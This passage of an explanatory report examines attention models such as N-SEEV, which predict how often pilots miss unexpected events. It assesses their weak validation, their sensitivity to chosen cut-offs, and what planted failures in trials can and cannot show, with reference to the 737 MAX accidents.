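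The program then makes an event appear somewhere and measures how long the eye takes to land on it, at two fixations per second. If the eye hasn't reached it after 15 fixations, or 7.5 seconds, the event counts as missed. The researchers ran each simulation 1,000 times and used the share of misses as the predicted miss rate. They set the expectancy of a truly surprising event to zero.

| Event | Predicted | Pooled studies |
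|---|---|---|
| First failure, outside the window | 39% | 50% |
| First failure, outside, with highway display | 41% | 55% |
| First failure, outside, without highway display | 28% | 33% |
| Later event, outside the window | 29% | 23% |
| Later event, inside the cockpit | 48% | 41% |

Wickens and colleagues report that the predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the results and fell within 14 percentage points of them in all six conditions. The table has five rows because one condition, later events outside the window, belongs to two of the three comparisons and is counted twice. Counting it once lowers the correlation to about 0.67. Even with six independent points, a correlation of 0.73 would have a *p*-value of about 0.10.

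The model's predictions are off by about 8 points on average across the six conditions, compared with 11.5 points for guessing the overall miss rate of 32 percent every time. The model correctly predicts the direction of all three comparisons, but its improvement over guessing is modest.

It is also not an independent test. The researchers chose the 7.5-second cut-off because it best fitted an earlier laboratory experiment and these same pooled data, and they admit there was "no firm basis" for it otherwise. A simplified version of the model shows how much the cut-off matters. Suppose each fixation has a 6 percent chance of landing on the event. The chance of missing it within 15 fixations is

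$$(1 - 0.06)^{15} \approx 0.40$$

The miss rate would be 54 percent with a cut-off of 5 seconds and 29 percent with a cut-off of 10 seconds, although the simulated pilot looks around in the same way in both cases. Gore and colleagues also tried two expectancy settings for later events and kept the one that fitted better. A single analyst chose the scores for the instruments.

### Predictions for cockpits that did not exist yet

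The researchers used N-SEEV to examine procedures planned for future US airspace. In one, pilots watch a traffic display and keep their own distance from other aircraft, a job that controllers normally do. The table shows the model's predictions of how often a single pilot would miss an unexpected event outside the cockpit, such as an aircraft that the display doesn't show.

| Situation | Predicted misses |
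|---|---|
| Light traffic | 50% |
| Heavy traffic | 55% |
| Heavy traffic, in cloud | 62% |
| The same, with an engine failure | 64% |
| The same, with heavy mental load | 83% |

The last step, which looks alarming, depends on one assumption. Gore and colleagues halved the simulated pilot's field of view to represent mental load. Attention may well narrow under stress, but nobody measured how much it narrows in this situation. In another procedure, close parallel approaches, the model predicts that pilots would miss 58 percent of faint engine warnings because they would be watching other instruments. The researchers had no data from pilots to check any of these figures against.

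One prediction does fit other evidence. The simulated pilot missed 22 percent of faint symbols that appeared on the attitude display but 60 percent of symbols that disappeared from it, and Sarter and Woods's pilots were similarly slow to notice when the glideslope pointer vanished. The model's prediction of the same miss rate for red and amber alerts is less convincing, and it surprised the developers.

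N-SEEV models only one pilot and leaves out sound. This version also had no separate setting for effort, although effort is one of the factors in the model's name. Crews divide the instruments between them, so a 50 percent miss rate for one pilot can't be assumed to fall to 25 percent for two, as it would if they scanned independently. The model covers only whether a pilot notices an event, so it would have been little help with the 737 MAX. Those pilots could hardly have missed a shaking control column, but they had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

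In 2017, Sebok and Wickens described three tools for predicting how people cope with imperfect automation, covering flight management, a remotely controlled robotic arm and an environmental control process. For the robotic arm, they compared predicted complacency with people's actual performance. For the control process, they compared predicted and measured times to detect and repair faults. Their check on the flight-management tool was weaker, because it compared the tool's ranking of three designs with the ranking experts predicted.

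Tests on military tasks are scarce. Wickens and colleagues reviewed 17 pilot-error modelling exercises, including a model for predicting errors with a fighter-cockpit interface. Only nine of the 17 had any data for checking the model, and none had a true quantitative validation. Errors are rare, so researchers struggle to collect enough of them to test a prediction.

Models are most useful for deciding what to plant. A program can compare fifty layouts of the drone crew's map overnight, and testers can then plant the failure in the two or three places where the simulated operator most often misses it. Models can also cover future systems that have no experienced crews yet. But models don't resolve the objection that real operators build up trust over months. Setting expectancy to zero is meant to represent an operator who never expects a failure, but the researchers could only check that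 setting against pilots in simulators.

### Finding a weakness or estimating a rate

How much the five premises matter depends on what the army wants from the trial. If it wants to find weaknesses, one clear case may be enough. Suppose a competent, properly briefed crew reads an old position to the air controller as if it were current. The testers replay the run and confirm that the simulator worked and that the time stamp was visible. They now know that the display can mislead a crew, and how. A warning on old positions costs little, so the army can add one without knowing whether 10 or 50 percent of crews would make the same mistake. The case for the warning would be stronger if the crew had been half expecting a failure and still made the mistake.

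If the remedy is expensive, such as halving the number of aircraft per crew, the army needs to know how often crews miss the failure, and all five premises matter. It also needs to know how often the failure happens in service, which a planted event cannot show because the testers decide when it occurs. Suppose service records show that the map loses position messages once in 1,000 flying hours and the fleet flies 10,000 hours a year. With a miss rate between 11 and 59 percent, crews would overlook between one and six failures a year. If the failure rate could be ten times higher or lower than the records suggest, the range widens to between 0.1 and 59 a year.

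The 737 MAX flights illustrate the same difference. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down, used the cutout switches, worked through three checklists and landed safely. Two crashes in three flights provide almost no information about how often crews would lose control. The 95 percent interval runs from 9 to 99 percent, and investigators examined these flights only because of the crashes. But according to the NTSB, the pilots' responses on all three flights did not match the assumptions in Boeing's safety assessment. Since this was true even of the crew that landed safely, a single simulator session with an ordinary crew and the false sensor reading might have been enough to cast doubt on the assessment.
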